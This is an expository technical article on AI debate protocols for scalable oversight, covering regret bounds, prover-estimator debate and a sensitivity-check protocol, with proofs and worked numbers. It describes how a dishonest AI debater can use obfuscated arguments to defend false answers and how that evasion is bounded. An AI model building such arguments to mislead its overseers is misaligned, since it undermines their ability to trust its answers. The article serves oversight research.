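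As with α, a challenger gives only a lower limit on B's regret, and the claim requires an upper limit. Timbers and colleagues also trained a challenger that learned to exploit their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A long record of strong play therefore doesn't rule out undiscovered refutations.

The original opponent's results are an even weaker guide. In Leduc poker, a near-optimal program beat the trained agent by 0.72 points per game, but the best possible opponent would have won by about 2.4, averaged over the two seats. The near-optimal program used a strategy that is safe against any opponent and did not target this agent's weaknesses. Similarly, a competent B may win few debates against A even though a B trained specifically against A would win many.

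### How far the counterexample reaches

A B that always concedes is "optimal" in the theorem's sense because the standard is worst-case loss. In the worst case, A makes every round irrefutable and B loses all 1,000, whatever its strategy. Lechner and colleagues observe that every strategy for B is therefore equally good by this standard. They conclude that B should minimize worst-case regret instead. A B that always contradicts has zero regret, and against it A's expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5.

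The example depends heavily on B being completely passive. Suppose B instead tosses a coin each round to decide whether to concede. A false answer with the weak argument then survives for two rounds on average, and A has a 1/2 chance of trying that combination before finding the right one, so it contributes one expected wrong answer. The false answer with the decisive argument loses at once and contributes another 1/2. A therefore expects about 1.5 wrong answers in 1,000 rounds, down from 333.5, although B still doesn't know the truth.

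Ordinary training, which rewards winning, would push B towards contradiction as soon as B tries it, because in any round the reply that avoids regret also wins. The choice between loss and regret changes which strategies count as optimal, but B would receive much the same reward for each reply either way.

The low loss rate in the theorem also depends on repetition, because A must discover an answer that B doesn't challenge and then reuse it. If A faced 1,000 unrelated questions once each, it could not learn which false answers B lets pass. If it guessed each time against a B that concedes, it would expect 500 wrong answers and 250 losses, and a 25% loss rate would at least look like a warning. But a trained model could learn something it can reuse across different questions, such as a style of argument that B never disputes.

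Conceding is also far from a best response for B, so this is not an equilibrium. When A keeps giving a false answer, B receives −1 per round and could receive +1 by changing its reply. This gain of 2 is the largest the payoffs allow.

An approximate equilibrium with a small slack α rules this out, and the claim about regret then limits A's wrong answers. Turning a loss into a win gains 2. If A could switch to giving true answers with irrefutable arguments, its loss rate is at most α/2, since otherwise it would gain more than α by switching. If B could switch to refuting every refutable answer, the rate at which it misses winnable debates is also at most α/2. Adding the two,

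wrong-answer rate ≤ α/2 + α/2 = α.

With α = 0.02, A is wrong on at most 2% of questions. The win rate alone could not provide this kind of bound.

It depends on both ideal strategies being available. However it is trained, a real B may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument. No strategy available to B would then improve its result, so the pair can be at equilibrium while A's false answers go unrefuted. B's regret, as Lechner and colleagues define it, would still be large, because they compare B with a player that knows the judge's rule and can always find the winning reply. Something similar could happen if B has forgotten how to refute lies, as Irving and colleagues feared.

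### Opponents who are wrong half the time

Replacing loss with regret still leaves some failures. In a second example from Lechner and colleagues, two debaters with the best possible worst-case regret give wrong answers in half the rounds, while two cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake.

There is one special question, e, and infinitely many numbered questions. The debaters know that the answer to every numbered question is 0. They don't know the answer to e, but on e the judge ignores the arguments and rules for the true answer. On a numbered question, one of A's two possible arguments guarantees a ruling of 0. If A makes the other, the judge follows B's reply. Which argument guarantees the ruling of 0 varies unpredictably from question to question.

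Cooperating debaters can answer 0 to every numbered question and guess on e. The first ruling on e reveals its answer, so they are wrong at most once.

When the debaters compete, A has to guess which argument is safe on each new numbered question, and a B that always contradicts A will win whenever A guesses wrong. Over 1,000 such questions, A's expected number of losses is 500, all while telling the truth. No strategy for A can improve on this. A's best worst-case regret is therefore 500, while B's regret is zero.

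The theorem then uses an A that answers at random every time it gets e. If e comes up in all 1,000 rounds, then on average this A loses 500 times and is wrong 500 times. Its regret is still no worse than 500, so it counts as optimal.

But this A ignores what it has seen. After one round on e, it could repeat the judge's ruling. That version has the same worst-case regret. If e comes first and 999 new numbered questions follow, its expected number of losses is 0.5 + 499.5 = 500. It is wrong at most once. So optimal opponents need not fail here, and the example shows only that the worst-case standard is too weak to exclude a debater that doesn't learn. In their introduction, Lechner and colleagues make the stronger claim that learning is "impossible" for opposing debaters in some cases, but this example doesn't support it.

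A more convincing advantage of cooperation is that the debaters can choose arguments to test the judge. Suppose they face one of the same four judges. In the first round, A answers 1 with argument 0, and B replies 0. If the judge rules for 1, argument 0 must be decisive and the true answer must be 1. If the judge rules for 0, three of the four judges remain possible. In the second round, A answers 0 with argument 1, and B again replies 0. The second ruling always matches the true answer, so the debaters know the answer after two rounds and have been wrong at most once, whichever judge they face.

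Lechner and colleagues generalise this with what they call the *debate learning dimension*. An adversary picks each question and, after seeing the debaters' answer and arguments, gives any ruling that at least one judge still on the list could give. The dimension is the number of mistakes this adversary can force, however cleverly the debaters cooperate. They prove that it equals the lowest limit on mistakes that any deterministic strategy can guarantee. If it is infinite, no such strategy can guarantee a finite limit. Because the debaters never see a true answer, they must keep a separate tally of past mistakes for each answer that could still be true. The dimension is 1 both for the four judges and for the example with e.

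These results assume that the debaters cooperate. A developer can reward winning, because the judge announces the winner, but can't reward a low number of mistakes without knowing the true answers. The case for making debaters compete was that B would expose A's errors to earn its own reward. If the debaters instead shared the goal of truth, the developer would need another way to make sure they pursue it.

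### From a mistake count to an error rate

A limit on mistakes during training is not yet a statement about new questions. The standard way to get one is *online-to-batch conversion*. A changes during training, so a run of T rounds produces T successive versions of it. Each version answers one question that had no influence on it, because the developer draws the question only after that version exists. Its answer is thus a fair test of that version, although a test with a single question. Averaged over the whole run, these tests are informative. With probability at least 1 − δ,

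average wrong-answer rate of the T versions ≤ M/T + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / T ).

The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives the full proof, which uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality extended to measurements that may depend on earlier ones. At 95% confidence, the margin is 7.7 percentage points for 1,000 rounds and 0.8 for 100,000.

If the developer picks one of the T versions at random, that version's expected wrong-answer rate is the expected number of mistakes divided by T, with no margin. With four possible judges and a B that always contradicts, the rate is at most 1.5/1,000, or 0.15%. With a B that concedes, it is 33%.

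The mistake limits above hold for any sequence of questions, even one that an adversary chooses, but the conversion, like Hoeffding's inequality, requires independent draws from the distribution of future questions. A developer who orders the questions from easy to hard, or who picks each question in response to the last debate, breaks this condition. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (2024) extends the method to some sequences of dependent questions.

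As with no-regret learning, the guarantee covers the average version, not the last. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile compare ways to choose a version in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*. If the outputs are numbers and the loss function is convex, the developer can average all the versions into one. Averaging doesn't work when an answer is simply right or wrong. Another method tests every version on a separate set of labelled questions. The paper shows how to avoid needing that set by scoring each version on the training questions that came after it and penalizing versions with few such questions. A simpler rule keeps the version that went longest without a mistake.

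All three selection rules use true labels, which debate training lacks. Counting lost debates instead of mistakes would defeat the purpose, because in the example with four judges, the version that goes longest without a loss can be the one whose false answer B concedes every time. Picking a version at random needs no labels, so it is the only one of these methods that can be used directly in debate training.

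The developer also needs a bound on M, since nobody observes it. A theorem about the debaters, such as a limit on their combined regret, could provide one. Suppose A loses 50 of 1,000 training debates and someone could show that B lost at most 30 debates it could have won. Then M is at most 80, and with 95% confidence A's versions are wrong on average on at most 8% + 7.7% = 15.7% of new questions. Without the limit on B's regret, the developer has only the 50 losses. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove their basic inequality for any bounded loss, so it also applies to lost debates, but the resulting bound of 5% + 7.7% = 12.7% limits only how often A loses.

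## Prover-estimator debate: a bound on wrong answers at approximate equilibrium

The regret bound on A's mistakes assumes that B can find a refutation whenever one exists. When an argument is long, B may be certain that A is wrong but have no practical way to show where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for this situation. They prove that, under certain conditions, A answers almost all questions correctly at every approximate equilibrium, and their proof gives an explicit formula for the wrong-answer rate.

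### Flaws that neither debater can find

Suppose A claims that a certain 2,048-bit number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run the Miller-Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number has factors without finding them. Finding the factors is so hard that a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty. A picks a dividing point and claims that the number has no factor below it and none above it. B knows that at least one of these sub-claims is false, but if it could reliably tell which, it could factor the number. If B guesses, A splits the range again, and after many guesses B will almost certainly be disputing a range that contains no factor. B didn't have this problem when A miscounted the primes below one million, because it could count the primes in each half.

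Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument* in *Debate update*. They point out that an honest argument can look much the same to the judge. An honest debater would show that the number has factors by proving that the test is reliable, and a dishonest opponent could reply that the proof must contain a mistake it can't locate. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other doesn't. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

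Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime-number example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why a proof about the test is much easier to check than a claim about factors. But they saw the same problem when people debated physics questions, and they describe how a debater can produce it. To defend an answer, the debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments on these questions were also long. In two examples, the argument already had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge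 often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

One remedy is to make A write out its whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an earlier protocol in which A does this, B points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. B can find any flaw by checking the steps one at a time. However, each step must be simple enough for a person to judge, and an argument in such steps may be far longer than the reasoning the model uses. If a model takes 10,000 steps to solve a task, and justifying each one takes 10,000 steps that a person can judge, A has to write 100 million steps. If A expanded only the step that B disputes, it would write only about 20,000 steps, but B would again have to know which step to dispute.

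### How the debate runs

In prover-estimator debate, B doesn't have to find the flaw. It only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and A decides which sub-claim to examine next. For a yes-or-no question, the debate runs as follows:

1. A answers the question, and B gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. A says whether B's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into sub-claims that settle it by an agreed rule, such as "true if most of these are true".
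3. B gives probabilities for the sub-claims. These can depend on one another, so B can say that two sub-claims are likely to be true or false together.
4. A computer draws a truth value for each sub-claim at random from B's probabilities and applies the rule. This tests B's consistency. If B gave the claim a 70% chance, its probabilities for the sub-claims should make the claim come out true 70% of the time.
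5. A picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. After d such rounds, the judge rules directly on the last sub-claim.

For the final ruling, the judge gets the evidence from a copy of A that has not seen the debate, so A can't tailor its evidence to the sub-claim it ended up with.

After each draw, and again after the judge's ruling, A receives

stake × direction × (outcome − B's probability),

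and B receives the negative of this. The direction is +1 if A said "too low", −1 if it said "too high", and 0 if it said "about right". The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose B gave a probability of 70% and A called it too low. A gains 0.3 times the stake if the outcome is true and loses 0.7 times the stake if it is false. If 70% was exactly right, A's average gain is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. A can therefore profit only if it knows in which direction B is wrong.

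The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, they are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, followed by 1 for the judge's ruling. The computer also draws an answer from B's first probability, and A receives an opening payment of 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/256 in this example, if the draw matches its own answer. When both debaters are honest and know the answers, B's probabilities are always right and A earns only this opening payment.

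### How far errors can spread

The factor ρ measures the stability of A's argument. Suppose B's probability for each sub-claim is within e of the true value. An argument is *ρ-stable* if B's implied probability for the conclusion is then off by at most ρ × e, however B arranges its errors.

For example, suppose a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims and all ten are true. If B puts a 1% chance of failure on each and never lets two fail together, the conclusion fails 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. Now suppose the conclusion needs any two of three sub-claims and all three are true. If B puts a 10% chance of failure on each, it makes the conclusion fail most often by giving each of the three pairs a 5% chance of failing together. The conclusion then fails 15% of the time, so ρ is 1.5. If the conclusion needs a majority of 99 sub-claims and all are true, at least 50 must fail together for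 the conclusion to fail, so ρ is 99/50, or about 2.

The first version of the preprint, from June 2025, used a different definition. It required ρ to be below 1, so that errors would shrink on their way up the argument, and it limited B's error on each sub-claim given the outcomes of the earlier ones. This definition leaves out an important case, in which B's errors on different sub-claims occur together. In the example with three sub-claims, B can give a 10% chance that all are false and a 90% chance that all are true. B is then off by 10 percentage points on each sub-claim and also on the conclusion, so the error hasn't shrunk. If the first sub-claim comes out false, B is completely wrong about the other two, which breaks the old limit. But this happens in only one draw in ten, so on average A can't gain much by pointing it out.

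B can do this with any argument whose conclusion would change if all the sub-claims changed, so ρ can't be below 1. The July 2026 revision limits B's overall error on each sub-claim, lets the errors be correlated in any way, and allows ρ to be 1 or more. It also raises the stakes by ρ each round, whereas the first version used a ratio based on the old definition.

### Why an honest A gets paid

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem (Theorem 6.1) has two parts. By the *completeness* part, if an honest A knows the answers to the question and to every sub-claim, and has a ρ-stable argument, then its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any B, even one with unlimited computing power.

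To see why, suppose the correct answer is yes, but B gives it a probability of only 20%. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, A expects an opening payment of 0.2/256 rather than 1/256, so the lie saves B about 0.003. A answers that 20% is too low. If B then tells the truth about the sub-claims, the conclusion comes out true, and A gains 0.8 × 1/64 = 0.0125, four times what B saved.

B could instead lie about the sub-claims to stay consistent with its 20%. Since the conclusion must be off by 0.8 and the argument is 4-stable, B must be off by at least 0.2 on some sub-claim, and A picks that one. The error is now a quarter as large but the stake is four times as large, so if B tells the truth at this point it loses 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.0125, the same as before. If B lies to the end, it is still off by at least 0.0125 when the judge rules, with a stake of 1. B therefore loses more than it saved whenever it stops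 lying, and its best strategy against an honest A is to be honest.

### Why a dishonest A gets paid less

The *soundness* part of the theorem covers every strategy A might use, including obfuscated arguments. For each one there is a B, not too much larger than A, that holds A's expected payoff to at most

P(A's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The probability is over questions drawn from the training distribution. The designer chooses the small error η, and a smaller η requires a larger B. A gains almost nothing from arguing well for a false answer, because the only reward it can count on is the opening one, which it receives in proportion to how often it is right.

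*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares an obfuscated argument to a pull request that puts all of its logic into one giant function. The code probably has bugs, but even its author is unlikely to know where. Suppose A makes ten sub-claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. B gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. If A picks one and calls B's estimate too low, it gains 0.1 times the stake in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 times the stake in the tenth, so it gains nothing on average. Calling the estimate too high also averages zero. To profit on average, A would have to know something about the location of the flaw that B's estimates don't already reflect.

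The proof makes this precise with a form of *indistinguishability*. A can't tell B's probabilities from the truth if, for every simple test that can consult A a few times, the average result on the true values of the sub-claims differs by less than δ from the average result on values drawn from B's probabilities. A's payoffs are themselves such tests, so A can expect to win at most about 2δ in each round.

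Brown-Cohen and colleagues build such a B by starting with probabilities that treat every combination of truth values as equally likely. Whenever a test reveals a difference of δ or more, they shift the probabilities in the direction that reduces it, and they stop when no test reveals one. This is online gradient descent, a standard no-regret algorithm, and its regret bound limits the number of shifts. With q sub-claims, the limit is on the order of 2^q/δ² and doesn't depend on how large A is. The finished B consists of calls to A and some simple arithmetic.

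Nobody can run this procedure, because each shift uses the true answers. The theorem shows only that a suitable B exists, and training has to find one by other means. The bound on B's size is also modest only in that it grows slowly as questions get longer. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), so A may use only a few sub-claims at a time, and a factor of 1/η², which is about 655 million for the values used below. A smaller B might suffice, since these figures come from a worst-case construction.

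### The bound on wrong answers

Let (A, B) be any approximate equilibrium in which A is the leader and each debater has a slack of α. Let w be A's wrong-answer rate, and let K = ρ^(d+1). Suppose the two conditions for completeness can fail on a few questions, but these questions lower an honest A's expected payoff by at most 2ε/K. The proof of Theorem 6.2 compares A's payoff with what each debater could have achieved.

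By soundness, some opponent B′ would hold A to

(1 − w)/K + η.

B is within α of its best response, so switching to B′ would lower A's payoff by at most α. A's actual payoff is therefore at most

(1 − w)/K + η + α.

By completeness, an honest strategy A′ would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/K, even against the opponent that does best against it. A is within α of the best strategy for a leader, so A's actual payoff is at least

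(1 − 2ε)/K − α.

The lower limit can't exceed the upper one, so

(1 − 2ε)/K − α ≤ (1 − w)/K + η + α.

Multiplying by K and rearranging gives

**w ≤ 2ε + ηρ^(d+1) + 2αρ^(d+1).**

The first term covers questions for which A lacks a stable argument or can't produce the answers. The second comes from using a B of limited size, which can't match the truth exactly. The third comes from imperfect training, and α counts twice because both debaters can play suboptimally. If the designer chooses η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and training achieves an α smaller than ε/ρ^(d+1), the total is below 2ε + ε + 2ε = 5ε.

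The bound multiplies η and α by ρ^(d+1) because both are measured in payoff, and an honest A earns only 1/ρ^(d+1) per debate. Being wrong on 1% of questions reduces A's payoff by only 1% of that amount, so a slack that is tiny compared with the final stake of 1 can allow many wrong answers.

The upper limit on A's payoff is useful even without the rest of the proof. Rearranged, it gives

w ≤ 1 − K × (A's payoff) + ηK + αK,

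which requires neither a stable argument nor an A that plays well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that a developer can therefore tell from A's expected payoff whether training has succeeded. With K = 256, an honest A earns about 0.0039 per debate. If the trained A has an expected payoff of 0.0038, and ηK and αK are 1% each, its wrong-answer rate is at most 2.7% + 1% + 1% = 4.7%. The payoff is something a developer can measure without truth labels. The developer must still know that B is within α of its best response, which, as before, training a challenger can't prove.

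### Whether training could settle on a dishonest equilibrium

A proof that honesty is *an* equilibrium would not rule out other, dishonest ones. Demski raises this worry in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* about a game with different payoffs, where a debater scores a point for an objection that the judge finds decisive and the other debater loses two. If both debaters are honest, neither gains by using a bad objection, since the opponent will expose it. But suppose every argument, good or bad, has some fake rebuttal that convinces the judge at first. A debater who doesn't trust its opponent may then do best by conceding immediately, to avoid repeatedly losing two points. Honest debaters also concede early, because they have nothing to object to, so short debates don't show which equilibrium training has reached.

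Demski later added a note calling this analysis "pretty weird". The game's payoffs were meant to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever, but if a debater can always find another convincing reply, no scoring rule lets the judge tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Demski concedes that the post gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum payoffs.

Theorem 6.2 rules out dishonest equilibria in prover-estimator debate because its proof applies to any approximate equilibrium. If A were wrong on more than 5ε of questions, either B could gain more than α by switching to B′, or A could gain more than α by switching to honesty. A's gain doesn't depend on B's cooperation, because completeness guarantees the honest payoff against every B. In Demski's game, by contrast, if only one debater becomes honest, it may just face more fake rebuttals.

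The theorem also covers ordinary equilibria, in which neither debater leads. If A can't gain more than α by switching strategies against the current B, it also can't when B adapts to the switch, because adapting only lowers A's payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still recommend updating B several times for each update to A, so that A always learns from debates against a B close to its best response.

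The theorem assumes that the debate ends after d rounds and that the judge's final ruling is correct, so it does not cover fake rebuttals. If false evidence convinced the judge at that stage, the error would be the judge's and would need separate treatment.

### What the factor ρ^(d+1) costs

The numbers below are a worked example and do not come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Suppose the developer wants A to be wrong on fewer than 5% of questions, so ε is 0.01. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, ρ^(d+1) is 4⁴ = 256, and the slack must satisfy

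α < 0.01/256 ≈ 0.00004.

With the slack of 0.02 used in earlier examples, the last term alone would be 2 × 0.02 × 256 = 10.24, or 1,024%, which makes the bound on the wrong-answer rate vacuous.

Some of the slack comes from judging the debaters on a sample of questions. Even if training reaches an exact equilibrium on the sample, the uniform bound gives only a 2τ-equilibrium on new questions. Setting α = 2τ means that τ must be below about 0.00002. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the required sample size is

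n = 2 ln(2|A||B|/δ)/τ² ≈ 5.2 billion × ln(2|A||B|/δ).

For 1,000 strategies on each side and 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 17.5 and n is about 92 billion judged debates. For the two compressed language models described earlier, whose τ was 0.22 on 456,285 questions, n would be roughly 60 trillion. The requirement grows with the square of ρ^(d+1), so the structure of the argument matters more than the number of strategies:

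| ρ | d | Honest payoff | Largest α for ε = 0.01 | n, to be multiplied by the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 1/5 | 0.002 | 2 million |
| 2 | 3 | 1/16 | 0.0006 | 20 million |
| 4 | 3 | 1/256 | 0.00004 | 5.2 billion |
| 4 | 5 | 1/4,096 | 0.000002 | 1.3 trillion |
| 10 | 3 | 1/10,000 | 0.000001 | 8 trillion |

This many debates is sufficient, but fewer may be enough. The uniform bound covers every pair of strategies, including pairs that training would never produce. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for payoffs spread over their whole range, so it requires about 4.8 billion debates to measure even one fixed pair's payoff to within 0.00004 at 95% confidence. But if both debaters are nearly always honest, A's payoff is exactly 1/256 in almost every debate. An inequality that takes this low variation into account, such as Bernstein's, could require far fewer debates for such a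 pair.

The alternatives to this protocol can also require many debates. In ordinary recursive debate, if B can't locate A's single flaw, it has to choose among q sub-claims at random in each of d rounds, so it finds the flaw about once in q^d debates. With 99 sub-claims and three rounds, this is about once in 970,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. For a majority of 99 true sub-claims, that is only about eight. This estimate counts debates until the first useful signal, whereas the sample sizes above are for certifying the result.

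### Which questions the theorem covers

The theorem requires A to know a great deal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *provable* if a single strategy available to A correctly answers the question and every sub-claim that can come up in the debate, so being right about the main question by intuition isn't enough. The exceptions must also be rare. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, A could lose up to about 1.33 on an exceptional question but earns only 1/256 on a normal one. Unless something limits these losses, the exceptions can make up at most about six questions in 100,000 if they are to lower A's average payoff by no more than 2ε/256.

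B, in turn, must be able to draw on whatever A knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asks what happens if A knows where the flaw is and B doesn't. Irving replies that in the theory, both debaters have the same set of heuristics, which in practice means using the same model or similar models for both. If A is a much stronger model, it may be able to make arguments that B can't defend against.

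A also needs a stable argument, and many correct arguments are unstable. Commenting on the first version, Barnes said the protocol does not solve the examples she and Christiano had used to describe the problem. She noted that its definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The revised definition admits these arguments but reduces A's payoff for making them. A conclusion that needs all ten of its sub-claims has a ρ of 10, and three rounds of such arguments reduce the honest payoff to 1/10,000. So the protocol can keep A from gaining by falsely claiming that a number is prime, yet reward A very little for a correct but fragile proof that it has factors. A designer who sets ρ = 4 in effect accepts that A may be unable to win with such a proof.

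Brown-Cohen and Irving accept this limitation, and describe stability as necessary for the protocol to be useful but not for it to be safe. Soundness holds for unstable arguments too, so they don't help A gain from false answers. But without completeness, an honest A may not get a higher payoff than a dishonest one, and the bound of 5ε no longer applies. The developer would see a low payoff and could decline to use A's answers, but wouldn't learn whether they were true.

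Stable arguments exist when the claims the judge rules on have enough independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this with a construction that takes majority votes at each stage, following von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. They compare stability to a common check in medical research, in which reviewers drop one study at a time from an analysis to see whether the conclusion changes. They leave open how often real questions have such evidence, and whether a judge can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent or derive from the same source. For mathematics, they suggest having the debaters write machine-checked proofs and using debate only for claims that depend on fuzzier evidence.

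Finally, the theorem bounds an average over the training distribution, so A's wrong answers could all fall on one rare kind of question. A single debate doesn't identify such questions, because the payoff in one debate is only loosely related to whether A was right. If A tells the truth and B gives the true answer a 60% chance, A misses the opening payoff in four debates out of ten. The later protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces the average with a guarantee for each question.

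## Debate with a sensitivity check: a guarantee for each question

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over questions, and B's strategy for keeping a dishonest A from profiting has to be built for that particular A. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen) changes the rules so that one fixed strategy for B works against every A on every question. Instead of estimating probabilities, B now either shows that A's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case A loses, or picks one sub-claim at random for the debate to continue on.

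### Catching a lie without knowing where it is

In Li and colleagues' example, an AI system is doing a social science research project. A claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified, and everyone has agreed to accept this if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and A says that 66 of them support the assumption. If the majority is in fact against it, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of A's 66 claims must be false. Even without knowing which ones are false, B can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, slightly over 1/4, of picking a false one.

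Now suppose A says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false claim among the 50 would reverse the majority, and B's chance of picking it would be 1/50. Under the protocol, B doesn't have to find the false claim. B only has to point out that the argument depends on every one of the 50 papers, and A loses the debate even if its answer is true.

The two arguments differ in their *fractional block sensitivity*. A set of sub-claims is *sensitive* if the conclusion would change were A's answers to all of them wrong. B gives each sub-claim a nonnegative weight so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight. In the first argument, every sensitive set contains at least 17 of the 66 papers, so a weight of 1/17 on each paper is enough, and the total is 66/17, or about 4. In the second,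 each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

B picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. If A's conclusion is false, the sub-claims A got wrong form a sensitive set. Their weights add up to at least 1, so B picks one of them with probability at least 1 divided by the total weight.

The weights can differ between claims. Suppose a conclusion requires one key claim and any two of three supporting claims, and A says all four are true. The key claim is a sensitive set by itself, so it needs a weight of 1. Any two supporting claims form a sensitive set, so each supporting claim needs a weight of 1/2. The weights total 2.5, so B picks the key claim 40% of the time and each supporting claim 20% of the time. If A's false claims are enough to overturn the conclusion, B has at least a 40% chance of picking one of them.

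Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable, in the sense used for prover-estimator debate, exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. Stability depends on how thinly someone can spread errors over the sub-claims and still reverse the conclusion, while the weights determine how reliably a random check can find those errors. The two problems have the same optimal value by linear programming duality.

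### The rules and the guarantee

The designer sets ρ and d in advance, and the debate runs as follows:

1. A answers the question.
2. A breaks its claim into sub-claims and commits to an answer for each. If these answers don't yield A's claim under the agreed rule, A loses.
3. B computes the weights. If they total more than ρ, A loses.
4. Otherwise B picks a sub-claim at random according to the weights, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on A's answer to it.
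5. After d rounds, the judge rules on the last sub-claim. A wins if its answer matches the ruling.

By the completeness theorem, an honest A wins every debate on a question if it can answer every sub-claim that may come up and its argument stays within ρ at each step. Prover-estimator debate requires the same conditions, so the new protocol doesn't extend debate to fragile arguments.

By the soundness theorem, if A's answer is false, A loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever it does. In each round, B has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving from a false claim to a false sub-claim. If this happens d times in a row, the judge rules on a false claim and A loses. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, A's chance of losing is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.

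Both theorems hold for each question separately, so even on a rare kind of question, each false answer would lose at least one debate in 64 on average. A developer worried about a particular answer can rerun the debate on it. A false answer has less than a 5% chance of going 191 runs without a loss.

### One strategy against every opponent

Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. Under the Stackelberg condition of prover-estimator debate, B may have to change its strategy whenever A changes tactics. In the new protocol, B's strategy is fixed before A moves, and A can't lower the 1/64 by learning that strategy.

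"Dominant" describes A's position better than B's. An honest A with a suitable argument always wins, so no other strategy can beat honesty. But if B knows which papers A misreported, it can do better by picking one of those than by choosing at random as prescribed. B's prescribed strategy is close to the best against false answers only if the debaters repeat the debate until B has caught almost all of them.

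Li and colleagues also write that training towards a dominant strategy is "much more stable and tractable" in practice than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium. They report no experiments and cite no evidence for this. One reason to expect it is that an A that trains against a fixed B faces an ordinary learning problem and can't cycle with its opponent. The reward may still be hard to learn from, because a false answer might lose only once in 64 debates.

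The closest experiment, in Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), tested the older protocol. They trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on prover-estimator debates about long reading passages, updating B in every iteration and A in every fifth to approximate a leader and a follower. B's accuracy stayed around 60%, and A barely changed from its starting model. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts as limitations. They also trained B to match a stronger model's labels rather than to win. Their result suggests that the older protocol is hard to train at this scale, but they didn't compare it with the newer one, so the result can't show that the newer one is easier to train.

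### From the loss rate to the wrong-answer rate

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an A that answered every question falsely could still win 63 debates out of 64, a win rate of 98.4%. But because the protocol guarantees a minimum chance of catching a false answer, the developer can use A's loss rate to bound how often it answers falsely. The bound below follows in one step from Li and colleagues' soundness theorem, though they don't state it.

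Let w be A's wrong-answer rate. Each false answer loses at least 1/ρ^d of the time, so the false answers alone give A a loss rate of at least w/ρ^d. Therefore

**wrong-answer rate ≤ loss rate × ρ^d.**

If A loses 0.1% of its debates, it is wrong on at most 0.1% × 64 = 6.4% of questions. In the running example, A lost 5% of its debates, which gives a vacuous bound of 320%. With these values of ρ and d, the bound is vacuous for any loss rate above about 1.6%.

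The bound requires no answer key, and it holds whether or not A plays well. With the earlier inequality, wrong-answer rate ≤ loss rate + false-win rate, the developer had to find some limit on false wins. This protocol provides one, because A can expect at most 63 false wins for every false answer that loses.

The developer must estimate the loss rate from a sample, and the factor of 64 also multiplies the sampling error. If A loses 10 of 10,000 debates on different questions, its loss rate is below 0.17% with 95% confidence (by an exact binomial calculation), so it is wrong on at most about 11% of questions. If A loses none of 3,800 debates, the bound on wrong answers is about 5%. These samples are far smaller than the 92 billion debates in the prover-estimator example because the developer only measures one A against a known B and doesn't have to certify an equilibrium over all possible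 pairs.

Equilibrium still helps predict whether training will produce a low loss rate. If A could switch to an honest strategy that wins every debate, its loss rate at an α-equilibrium is at most α/2, as before, so it is wrong on at most a fraction αρ^d/2 of the questions. Keeping this below 5% requires α to be below about 0.0016, which is 40 times the slack that prover-estimator debate allowed with the same ρ and d.

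The developer can also run several debates on each question, with A's answer fixed beforehand, and count a loss if A loses any of them. An honest A that meets the conditions wins all of them, so repetition costs it nothing. The table shows the bound when A loses at least one run on 1% of questions, leaving out sampling error:

| Runs per question | Minimum chance of catching a false answer | Bound on wrong answers | Judged debates for 1,000 questions |
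|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 64% | 1,000 |
| 16 | 22% | 4.5% | 16,000 |
| 64 | 63% | 1.6% | 64,000 |
| 200 | 96% | 1.0% | 200,000 |

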